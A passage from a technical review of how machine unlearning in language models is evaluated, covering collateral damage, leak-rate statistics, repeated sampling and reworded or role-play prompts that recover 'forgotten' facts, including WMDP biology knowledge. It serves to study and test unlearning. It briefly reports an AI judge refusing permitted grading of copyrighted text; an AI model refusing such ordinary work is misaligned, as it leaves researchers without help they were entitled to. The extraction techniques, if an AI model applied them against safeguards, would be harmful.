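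The first stage of the method protects only the remote examples. After that stage, the model met the constraint by still classifying 100% of the remote training pictures correctly, but it classified only 0.1% of the adjacent ones correctly, so it had lost the ability to recognize almost the whole fish group.

The second stage repairs the adjacent examples with the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g_{\text{adj}} - \text{Proj}_V\, g_{\text{adj}}\right)$$

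where g_adj is the gradient of the adjacent loss and V is the plane that contains the forget and remote gradients. Removing the part of g_adj that lies in this plane lets the adjacent loss fall while the other two stay nearly constant. Cheng and colleagues prove that each step changes those two losses only in proportion to the square of the step size. They combined the projection with the penalty on sorted losses described earlier.

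The table shows percentage accuracy on new pictures. SalUn, GDR and DELETE are earlier methods for classifiers. GDR also corrects gradient directions to reduce conflict.

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish (adjacent) | Everything else (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| GDR | 8.7 | 22.3 | 79.9 |
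| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE almost eliminated the model's accuracy on the other fish classes, but average accuracy over all 99 retained classes fell only from about 85% to 79%. The two-stage method lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on the other fish and about four on everything else.

Some of the damage comes from making a model forget more than it would if it were retrained without the unwanted data. A model retrained without aquarium fish still labelled 38% of the aquarium fish training pictures as fish, presumably because they look like other fish. Pushing that figure to zero means making the model unlearn part of what fish in general look like.

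The repair worked less well in another image-classifier test, on photographs of celebrities. Accuracy on adjacent faces fell from 90% to 75%, while accuracy on remote ones rose slightly. Gradient ascent and DELETE both reduced accuracy on adjacent faces to zero.

Their one experiment on text used RoBERTa, a language model they trained to label sentences as toxic or normal. They first taught it to label every sentence about LGBTQ people normal, then tried to undo this for the toxic ones. Harmless sentences about the same people were the adjacent set. Their method cut the share of toxic test sentences labelled normal from 78% to 14%. Accuracy fell from 95% to 86% on the harmless sentences and hardly changed on all other sentences. With SalUn, accuracy on the harmless sentences fell to 58%, so a moderation system using that model would flag about two in five of them.

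The method also requires identifying which examples are adjacent. On the fish pictures, choosing them automatically by similarity inside the original model worked about as well as using the known groups. These classifiers don't write text, so the size of the damage may not carry over to chatbots, although the damage seems to be uneven there too.

### Neighbouring facts in language models

Tian and colleagues found that gradient ascent removed private facts about authors from a model but lost many of the public ones too. They tested this with KnowUndo, a benchmark they built to separate what a model should forget about a person or book from what it should keep. For instance, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still name her best-known work. The benchmark's privacy half covers 60 invented authors. Its forget set has 510 questions on details such as parents, email addresses and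 home addresses, and its retain set has 549 on details such as genre, birth and awards.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran several newer methods on the same material with a seven-billion-parameter Llama. The first two columns show word overlap with the correct answers, and the third shows the score on the MMLU exam.

| Model | Private facts | Public facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.445 |
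| Retrained without the private facts | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.464 |
| NPO | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.450 |
| SimNPO | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.438 |
| Gradient ascent plus a retain loss | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.428 |
| RMU | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.361 |

After NPO, the model lost much of what it knew about the same authors' public lives. Neither MMLU nor the style of the replies would have revealed this loss, because the MMLU score rose slightly and a language model rated the replies' fluency at 1.99 out of 2. But the retrained model also scored lower than the original on the public facts, so true forgetting would itself lower the score to 0.57. By that standard, unlearning caused about half of the loss under NPO, and SimNPO caused no extra loss.

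*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether making a model forget a famous person harms its knowledge of related subjects. It has 200 people as targets and 11,379 questions about subjects linked from their Wikipedia pages. It provides no forget set or retain set, so developers have to write or generate their own training examples. The score measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply (*From Anchors to Supervision*, 2026). Jin and colleagues tested six methods on two models and found that forgetting a person also harmed knowledge of the linked subjects.

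*DUSK* (2025) deals with facts that appear in several documents. When one of those documents must be removed, the model should lose only the facts unique to it. The model should keep the facts that the remaining documents also support, as well as those unique to each remaining document. This follows from the retraining standard, since a model trained on the remaining documents would still learn the shared facts. But a forget loss applied to every sentence of the deleted document also trains the model against those shared facts.

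*KUDA* (2026), however, reports that its method removed the targeted knowledge on TOFU with almost no loss of neighbouring or general knowledge. But TOFU is an easy test of this, because it may have little neighbouring knowledge to damage. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues counted the names that appear in both the forget set and the retain set, as a share of all the names in either. The share was 0.6% when the forget set held 1% of the TOFU authors and 4.7% when it held 10%, compared with 54% for the private facts in KnowUndo. Shared names are only a rough sign of shared features inside a model.

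### Would a general exam notice?

Xu and colleagues treat the protection of non-target information and the preservation of general ability as separate questions, and the KnowUndo results support separating them. MMLU has no questions about invented authors, so it can detect the loss of their awards or birthplaces only if the same change also harms something it tests. MMLU understated the damage from RMU. Its score fell by about a fifth, while overlap on the public facts fell by almost nine tenths.

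The opposite happened in Agrawal and Huang's trials, where a model kept nearly all its retain-set answers but lost much of its MMLU score. Developers therefore need to test a model with both a general exam and questions on topics close to the forget set.

Small samples make a general exam even less sensitive. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), RWKU uses 171 MMLU questions for each target. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is almost four points, so the exam could easily miss a three-point loss after a single person's removal. Averaging over many targets reduces the error but hides which removals did the most harm.

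### When refusals spread

Refusals spread to questions that a model can answer because every example in the forget set trains it to begin with the same words, and refusing all questions about authors would fit those examples as well as refusing only questions about two named authors. The training examples have to include some that fit only the narrower rule.

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far refusals spread when they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse questions about a video that the video did not settle. When the prompt allowed it to answer, guess or refuse, the model refused 15.7% of the questions that the video did settle, up from 2.7%. It also refused 92% of the questions on which visible clues supported a reasonable guess, up from 51%.

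The group then trained another copy on the same data, changing only the target for those in-between questions from a refusal to a cautious guess. This copy falsely refused 2.1% of answerable questions, slightly below the original rate. So the spread of refusals depended heavily on how the model learned to handle borderline cases. For unlearning, this suggests adding training questions that closely resemble the forget set but should still be answered, such as questions about other historical novelists.

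The video model learned to refuse when its input lacked the evidence, whereas an unlearned model has to refuse even though it may still contain the answer. The closest text-only evidence comes from Entesari and colleagues, who found on TOFU that DPO with refusals damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep, but their score doesn't separate false refusals from wrong answers.

### Choosing the examples to forget

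A real request may name only a song or a book, so someone has to decide which text to train on. Jha, Allouah and colleagues studied this choice in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), using 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each request covered 50 works that a model could partly recite. The aim was to stop the model from reciting those works while keeping its ability to recite others and to answer factual questions about all the works.

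The researchers tested recitation by giving the model 100 characters of a work and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 100. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was at least 0.001.

Finding the right training text is hard because popular works are scattered across many documents. Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. On the web, Jha and colleagues found its lyrics in a Python file, a newspaper report and a review of a sandwich. About a fifth of a song by The Weeknd even matched a corpus compiled before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

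The experiments compared forget sets built by searching training corpora with one built from the exact passages used in the test. No practical system would have the test passages, but using them shows what happens when no search is needed. The table gives averages over three models for one of the searches and for the exact passages. The UNDIAL method trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting the scores of the tokens to forget.

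| Forget set | Method | Requested passages no longer extractable | Other passages no longer extractable | Average change on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
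| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

With SimNPO, switching the examples from search results to test passages took forgetting from almost none to complete, but it also damaged general ability. An eight-billion-parameter Llama lost 37.6 points on a set of reasoning tasks with the test passages, while its score hardly changed with the search results. With UNDIAL and the same test passages, the same model lost only 0.4 points. How much the choice of examples affects general ability therefore depends on the method.

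The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more training steps. Some of the difference may therefore come from how much text each search returned rather than which text it returned. Jha and colleagues count size as part of the choice of forget set.

Every combination that achieved strong forgetting also made the model worse at reciting the other works. Jha and colleagues suspect that this is because songs and books share so much language. Their test is also very sensitive. If 100 characters make about 25 tokens, a passage counts as extractable when its typical token has a probability of about 0.76 or more. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 therefore makes the passage fail the test, although the model has barely changed. Factual knowledge of the works declined much less than recitation did. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for UNDIAL with the test passages and by 9.6 for SimNPO.

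### Larger and repeated requests

Removing more information often does more damage. Jin and colleagues found that removing many people at once was much harder than removing one, and could make the model collapse. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran TOFU on a one-billion-parameter Llama, utility after NPO fell from 0.60 to 0.39 as the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors. With PDU and BLADE, which adjust the weight on the retain loss during training, utility stayed at about 0.59 or above. For NPO, the larger forget set also meant about ten times as many training steps.

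Requests to forget also arrive one after another. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested larger and successive requests on the BBC articles in MUSE, where the forget and retain sets use very similar vocabulary. PDU's combined score for forgetting and keeping was 0.58 on the standard request, slightly ahead of BLADE's. It fell to 0.005 when the request was four times larger, and to 0.02 after the second request in a series. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 throughout, including after four successive requests.

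PDU's near-zero scores mean that at least one of the measures combined in them was close to zero. It was probably retained knowledge, since Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attribute the failure to exploding gradients. They compared BLADE only with PDU in these tests, and they don't show whether different settings would have prevented PDU's failure. BLADE remained stable, but it didn't forget completely. After the standard request, it scored 0.55 for remembering the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 0.32 for a retrained model.

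A retain budget can fail over a series of requests even if every run stays within it. Suppose the retain loss starts at 0.20 and each request may raise it by up to 5% of its current value. After four requests the limit is 0.24, and after twenty it is 0.53, which lets the typical probability of a correct token fall from 82% to 59%. Measuring every budget from the original model prevents this drift, but the first few requests may then use up the whole allowance.

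## How much can a fixed list of questions prove?

Suppose a developer asks a model 40 questions about a subject it was trained to forget, and none of the replies contains the targeted information. Users will ask other questions, so the developer needs to know how often the model would reveal it in response to those. The 40 questions are a sample for estimating that rate, so the estimate has a margin of error.

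### From no leaks to an upper bound

If a model leaks on a fraction p of all the questions users might ask, n independent questions produce no leaks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10%, a clean result on 40 questions would happen only 1.5% of the time, so getting one is good evidence that p is lower. At p = 2% it would happen 45% of the time, so a clean result can't rule that out. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result has a probability of 5%:

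$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model reveals no withheld answers on a random sample of questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its leak rate is 7.2% for 40 questions and 0.75% for 400, or roughly 3/n for n questions. One leak among the 40 raises the bound to 11%. A developer who wants to show that the model leaks on fewer than one question in a thousand needs about 3,000 replies without a leak.

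These figures assume that the tester sampled the questions independently from the kind of questions that matter, and that nobody used them to train or select the model. The usual tests on TOFU violate these assumptions.

### Two authors and a reused exam

TOFU's smallest forget set has 20 questions about each of two authors. If a method tends to succeed or fail on a whole author at once, the 40 replies carry little more information than two would. Success on both authors gives a 95% upper bound of 78% on the share of authors the method fails on. The 400-question set covers only 20 authors, and success on all of them gives a bound of 14%.

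Those are the worst cases. For partial clustering, survey statisticians divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per author and ρ is the correlation between results for the same author. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 40 questions count as about eight independent ones, and the bound is about 30%.

A developer who cares only about these two authors still needs to test the model on new questions about them, because TOFU trains and tests on the same ones. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, they trained the model on 40 questions and scored it on those 40. This checks every question on the list but gives no bound on the model's failures on other questions. A model that refused those 40 exact strings and answered everything else would pass, and rewording the questions brings some answers back.

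Other benchmarks hold out some questions for testing. Using the privacy half of KnowUndo, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained on 400 of the questions to forget and tested on another 110. No leaks on 110 independent questions would give an upper bound of 2.7% on the leak rate. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for models that take images as well as text, scores forgetting on both the forget set and a separate test set.

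### Choosing the model that passes

New questions stop being an independent test once a developer uses them to pick a model. Developers are tempted to do this in unlearning because the training loss is a poor guide to the result. Yang and colleagues found on TOFU that the training loss changed steadily in one direction while the test scores first improved and then got worse. Their example search takes up to seven rounds of tuning, and six more when the model or dataset changes. Scoring a one-billion-parameter model on a single metric took them 0.05 minutes, compared with more than ten minutes for a training run, so a developer can score many candidates on the same questions with little extra time.

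Suppose ten candidate models each leak on 5% of new questions. Each has a 13% chance of answering 40 questions without a leak. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is 75%. The developer would release that model and report no leaks, although it is no better than the other nine. Real candidates come from similar runs and fail on many of the same questions, so that chance is usually smaller.

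The developer can correct for the search by dividing the 5% error among the candidates. With ten candidates, the bound from 40 clean replies rises from 7.2% to 12%. A simpler method is to hold back some questions and use them once, on the final model.

### Forget quality is a p-value

TOFU's own measure of forgetting doesn't count leaks. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

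$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded right answer}}$$

The test compares the probabilities a model gives to wrong and right answers, adjusting each for the length of the answer. One wrong answer about Carmen Montenegro replaces historical fiction with romance. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one has 0.4, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.5. A model with no preference has a ratio near 1.

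This produces one list of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model. Maini and colleagues compare the lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value, the test compares the share of ratios at or below that value in the two lists, and it takes the largest difference. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution.

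A low p-value is evidence that the models differ. A high one means only that the test found no difference. *GUARD* (2025) describes a higher p-value as supporting the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, but a test with too few questions also tends to give high p-values. With n questions per model, the gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

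An unlearned model fails the test if its gap from the retrained model exceeds 0.30 with 40 questions, or 0.10 with 400. Suppose it matches the retrained model on 30 of 40 questions but still remembers the other ten perfectly. The gap can't exceed 10/40, or 0.25, so forget quality (the test's p-value) is at least 0.16 and the model passes. If it remembered 100 of 400, the gap could also reach 0.25, but the p-value would be below one in ten billion and the model would fail.

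The test is more useful when a model fails it. Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on the 40-question set, and none reached a p-value of 0.05 even after ten passes over the data. Those models differed so much from the retrained one that even a weak test could detect the difference. On the larger forget sets, some models reached high forget quality but had become unusable.

The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question. A model that retains facts about one author and has lost those about another could produce the same set of ratios as a model with the opposite pattern.

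Forget quality also depends on how the right answer is worded. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, applied gradient ascent to 1% of TOFU. Forget quality improved, yet the model still gave the original answer word for word when asked about the jobs of an author's parents. When they scored the model on the original answers instead of reworded ones, forget quality dropped sharply.

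*SOUL* (2024) and TOFU both report a score called "forget quality", but the scores come from different tests with opposite scales, so comparing them directly is misleading. *SOUL* defines forget quality as 1 minus the p-value and treats a high number as a sign that the model behaves differently on the forget set and the retain set.

Cho and colleagues propose comparing the models on answers that they write themselves. For each question, they sample 100 answers from the retrained model and 100 from the unlearned one, then compute

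$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{retrained}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_u(y \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{unlearned}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_u(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where π_r and π_u are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning, even when the standard scores had improved. The comparison covers the whole range of replies to a question, but still only for the questions on the list. It also needs a retrained model, which developers of large models rarely have.

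### Scoring higher than a model that never learned the answers

Many papers rank methods by a single score for forgetting and keeping. On TOFU, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{U} + \dfrac{1}{1-P} + \dfrac{1}{1-R}}$$

U is utility, P is the average probability of the right answers in the forget set, and R is the word overlap between the model's replies and those answers. For the model retrained without 1% of the authors, U is 0.597, P is 0.166 and R is 0.414. The three terms in the denominator are 1.675, 1.199 and 1.706, so the score is 3/4.58, or 0.655. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the retrained model an upper bound, but two unlearning methods in their table score higher. The last column below changes the formula so that a method gets the maximum score on P and R when they match the retrained model's values, instead of when they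 reach zero.

| Model | Utility | Answer probability | Word overlap | Published score | Score for matching the retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.414 | 0.655 | 0.82 |
| PDU | 0.602 | 0.186 | 0.313 | 0.690 | 0.79 |
| RMU | 0.557 | 0.414 | 0.415 | 0.576 | 0.73 |
| BLADE | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.808 | 0.67 |

BLADE keeps almost exactly as much utility as the retrained model, so its higher score comes entirely from making the right answers far less likely than they are for a model that was never trained on them. If its utility fell by a third, from 0.599 to 0.40, it would still outscore the retrained model under the published formula. Under the changed formula, PDU ranks first among the three methods and BLADE last. The changed formula is only an illustration, and it also has a weakness, because two models can have the same averages and still answer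 different questions correctly.

The problem doesn't arise on the BBC articles in MUSE, where the retrained model scores 0.660 and no unlearning method beats it. On the Harry Potter books, however, BLADE beats the retrained model by 0.82 to 0.74.

A developer may have good reasons to push P and R below the retrained model's values. For example, a model should not reveal someone's home address even by a lucky guess. But the goal is then suppression, and a simple filter that blocked every question about the two authors would score close to the maximum. A score that is best when P and R are zero can't show that a model behaves as if it had never learned the answers.

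### What 25% means on a multiple-choice test

On WMDP, testers usually compare the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and take the highest as its answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) states the usual assumption that accuracy near 25% indicates success. But the model never has to write a sentence under this method, so the same score can also mean that it has lost the ability to handle the multiple-choice format. For example, a model that always picks D gets about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters.

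Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *Leak@k* that a Zephyr-7B model trained with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions however they sampled its answers. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. But when they asked for free text, it wrote gibberish instead of saying that it didn't know.

A model without the relevant knowledge can score above 25%, partly because the answer options give clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so always picking it would beat the 31.2% that Zephyr-7B scored after RMU. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually right. A small Gemma model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options, and it still answered 39 of those correctly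 in every order when the question was removed. A score close to 25% may therefore mean that unlearning has disrupted ordinary test-taking as well as knowledge of biology.

A score well below 25% on four-option questions suggests that the model still contains the answers. On 400 questions, guessing gives about 100 right answers, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A model with only 60 right is more than four standard deviations below that, so something other than chance is lowering its score. A model that always ranks the right option last scores zero, but anyone who notices can recover every answer by choosing its lowest-ranked option. A low score can also have other causes. The model may tend to pick a letter that is seldom correct, or the wrong options may match popular misconceptions. Testers can check for the first by shuffling the options.

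Asking the same question in several formats helps separate these cases. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds an "I don't know" option and varies details such as letter case to see whether the model's answer changes. It then shows the model its earlier choice, presented as somebody else's, and measures how often the model repeats it. A model that really lacks the information should keep choosing "I don't know".

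*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) looks at how a model spreads its probability over the answer options. Some methods train a model on false alternatives, which may hide the true answer without removing it. If the true answer is only hidden, the model should favour it and the planted answers over options it has never seen. With four options, an even spread has an entropy of 1.39 nats, while a model that gives 45% to each of two options and 5% to each of the others has an entropy of 1.02 nats. But a model that can no longer use the answer format may also spread its probability evenly, so high entropy doesn't prove that the true answer has been removed.

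A tester can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options' letters or to their full text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that these two scoring rules can lead to different conclusions about whether an attack restored a model's accuracy.

### Free text needs a marker

In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama, using WMDP's biology questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They marked the free-text answers by entailment, meaning a second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. RMU and NPO had the same multiple-choice accuracy but clearly different entailment scores. On one question, the RMU and NPO models both picked a wrong option, which counts as forgetting, and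 then produced nonsense when asked to write an answer.

The test format also affects how well refusal training scores. A model can't refuse on a multiple-choice test, so one that still knows the answer may well pick it. In tests by Fan and colleagues, refusal-based methods did worst on multiple choice, while their free-text results varied widely. DPO was the best of them in free text, and it also kept instruction following and school mathematics close to their original levels. NPO was about as good as RMU on multiple-choice tests of kept ability, but much worse at following instructions and doing school mathematics in writing.

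Free text is closer to what users see, but it is harder to mark. ROUGE recall, the word-overlap score on TOFU, measures how much of the reference answer appears in the reply in the same order. The reference answer for Montenegro has ten words: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a model gives the same sentence with "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction", eight of the ten words match and it scores 0.8, so the wrong answer looks like a leak. If it replies only "Historical fiction", which is correct, it scores 0.2 and appears to have forgotten the answer.

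Overlap works better when the reference is a short keyword, as on the BBC articles, where Reisizadeh and colleagues used it. For TOFU they preferred entailment and GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which gave similar results. Neither method detects gibberish, so testers also need a separate score for whether the answers make sense, like the Meaningful Score of Zeng and colleagues.

Model judges also make errors. If a judge misses one leak in five, finding no leaks on 400 questions gives an upper bound on the leak rate of 0.93% instead of 0.75%. If it wrongly reports a leak in 2% of harmless replies, it will report about eight leaks in 400 replies from a model that leaks nothing. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate leakage from 0 to 2, but its safety training made it refuse to mark replies about copyrighted text, so they used Opus 4.6 for that benchmark.

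Researchers have started to test the metrics themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) trained 30 models on the material to forget and 30 without it, then paired each model in the first group with each in the second, making 900 pairs. For each of 12 metrics, it counted how often the metric gave the higher knowledge score to the model trained on the material. A perfect metric does so in all 900 pairs and a useless one in about half. The test also checks whether a metric stays reliable after small changes to the model, such as quantization, which stores the parameters with less precision.

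*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the comparison to 20 metrics and notes that quantization can lower ROUGE just by making the model write worse. Chen and colleagues compared 13 metrics for models that take images. They found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated informed from uninformed models best but did less well after quantization and retraining on the forgotten material. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first overall. A good result on such a test doesn't show how a metric scores damaged models, because a model that writes gibberish after unlearning resembles neither group of 30 models.

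### Asking the same question 200 times

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token, so a model gives the same reply every time. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. An answer that greedy decoding never produces can therefore still turn up for a user. If a model leaks in 1% of its replies to a question, the chance of at least one leak in 200 independent replies is

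$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87$$

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies the upper bound from the start of this discussion to many replies to one question, instead of to many questions. If none of 1,024 replies leaks the answer, the bound on the leak rate for that question is 0.29%. A leak rate that high would still give a 44% chance of at least one leak in the next 200 replies. For graded measures such as word overlap, the paper uses a more general bound that needs many more replies. With 1,024 replies, that bound can't go below 3.8%, even if none of them leaks anything.

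They tried this on the Llama-2 model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword of the right answer. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the books, but random sampling produced correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. These are upper bounds, not measured leak rates, and a question with no leaks in 28 replies could still have a bound just above 10%.

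Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Their leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing reply among k. They draw 200 replies to each question and average over every possible choice of k of them, which is more precise than drawing only k. For a yes-or-no measure with c leaks among n replies, it is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of 200 replies leak, leak@64 is 0.54. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU, with replies scored by entailment and no limits on the random sampling.

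| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The retrained model's results suggest that this conclusion is too strong for TOFU. That model was never trained on the authors in the questions, yet when given 128 attempts at each question, it answers 62% of them correctly at least once. If a guess has a 2% chance of being right, 128 guesses will include a right one 92% of the time. One question about the BBC articles asks which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model wasn't trained on the article, but one of its 64 replies gave the correct number, 669.

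The excess leakage over the retrained model is better evidence of remaining knowledge. For NPO, this excess is 0.04 with one reply and 0.12 with 128, so repeated sampling exposes knowledge that mostly doesn't show in a single reply. BLUR leaks less than the retrained model at every number of attempts in the table.

Sampling settings have a large effect on leakage. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable, while top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. On TOFU, leakage clearly grew with more attempts when top-p was 1, but hardly grew when it was 0.2, even at a high temperature, because that setting often leaves only the most probable token. A company that runs the model can keep top-p low, but anyone who downloads the model can raise it.

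Scholten and colleagues suggest training the model to be more certain of its replies on the forget set, so that random sampling rarely produces anything but the safe reply. Some other forget losses do the opposite and flatten the probabilities. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added this training to NPO, leakage on TOFU for a single reply was 0.246, slightly higher than with NPO alone.

RULE samples replies to the forget questions during training and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. This almost eliminates leakage, but TOFU uses the same questions for training and scoring, and RULE's leak@128 of 0.04 is far below the retrained model's 0.62. The result shows strong suppression on those questions. Drawing more replies doesn't add any questions. With 200 replies to each of 40 questions, the 8,000 replies still cover only two authors.

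## Do the answers come back when the questions change?

A user can ask for one fact in unlimited ways, but unlearning trains on only a few of them. On TOFU, training covers a single English wording of each question about Carmen Montenegro. A user could reword the question, put other text in front of it, offer a choice of answers or write in German. A user could also infer her genre from what the model says about her prizes, without ever asking about it. The further a question is from the training questions, the harder it is to tell what a right answer shows about the model.

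### Rewording and added context

The smallest change to a question is to reword it without changing its meaning. Choi and colleagues had a language model reword the TOFU questions for testing and told it to avoid copying more than three words in a row. But a single rewording is a weak test, because a model that withholds the answer may still give it when the question is worded another way.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. They had language models write 15 rewordings of each question. The unlearned model answered each rewording once on its own and once after three questions and answers from the retain set, which encourage it to keep answering. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the 30 replies. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, write this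 worst-case score as

$$J_W = \max_{i}\,\max\left(J_i,\; J_i^{\text{context}}\right)$$

where J_i is the judge's score, from 0 to 1, for the reply to rewording i, and J_i^context is the score when other questions come first. A model that leaks in one of 30 replies has an average leak rate of 3% but a worst-case score of 1. The average is closer to what ordinary users see, and the worst case to what a persistent one can get. *Cascade* (2026) uses an average. It puts each of 400 TOFU questions to the model in 11 forms, sorts them into five categories and weights the categories equally, so a model that always leaked in one category and never in the others would score 20%.

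Adding rewordings can raise a worst-case score but never lower it, so scores from tests with different numbers of rewordings aren't comparable. Lucky guesses can also raise it, as they can with repeated sampling. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing answers that are hard to guess: dates, names and places from five historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The table shows their results for a three-billion-parameter Llama with 100 questions to forget. Response quality is the share of comparisons in which the model's response to an ordinary instruction beats the original model's, so 0.50 means no change.

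| Model | Facts recovered in the worst case | Retained facts answered | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 60% | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6% | 45% | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50% | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12% | 59% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56% | 0.48 |

Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" with a loss whose gradients are very small at first. When the refusal's next token has a probability of 0.001, the gradient on the logits has a size of 0.007, compared with 2.0 for ordinary cross-entropy. They argue that this prevents the large early changes that damage the model.

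The worst-case test on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, used nine rewordings. It raised measured accuracy by 6 to 28% for the unlearned models, but also by 17% for the original. Some of the increase would therefore occur in any model, because even the original answers correctly under some wordings and not others.

Yüce and colleagues applied the same kind of test to an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. Worst-case leakage fell by 48% with NPO, 69% with SimNPO and 87% with RMU. It fell by 95% with their own method, ATWU, which learns which words of an answer convey the fact and concentrates the forget loss on them. JensUn reduced leakage by 98%, but its response quality dropped to 0.11, far below what its developers had measured on their own questions.

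On a one-billion-parameter Llama, ATWU and an older method called FUNDIAL both cut a verbatim recall score from 0.71 to below 0.05. But worst-case leakage fell by 84% with ATWU and only 41% with FUNDIAL, a difference that a test of exact recall would miss.

Rewording a question doesn't always bring back the withheld answer. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports leakage near zero on TOFU's official reworded questions. It uses diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

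### Role-play, claimed authority and other strategic prompts

In August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft published *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, which tests much larger changes to the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged. Their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41, respectively, with two authors to forget, but below 0.01 for both with twenty, so the group didn't test them further.

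The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's parameters. AltPO makes the true answer less likely and plausible alternatives more likely. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality was 0.999 for SimNPO, 0.919 for NPO and AltPO, and 0.765 for RMU.

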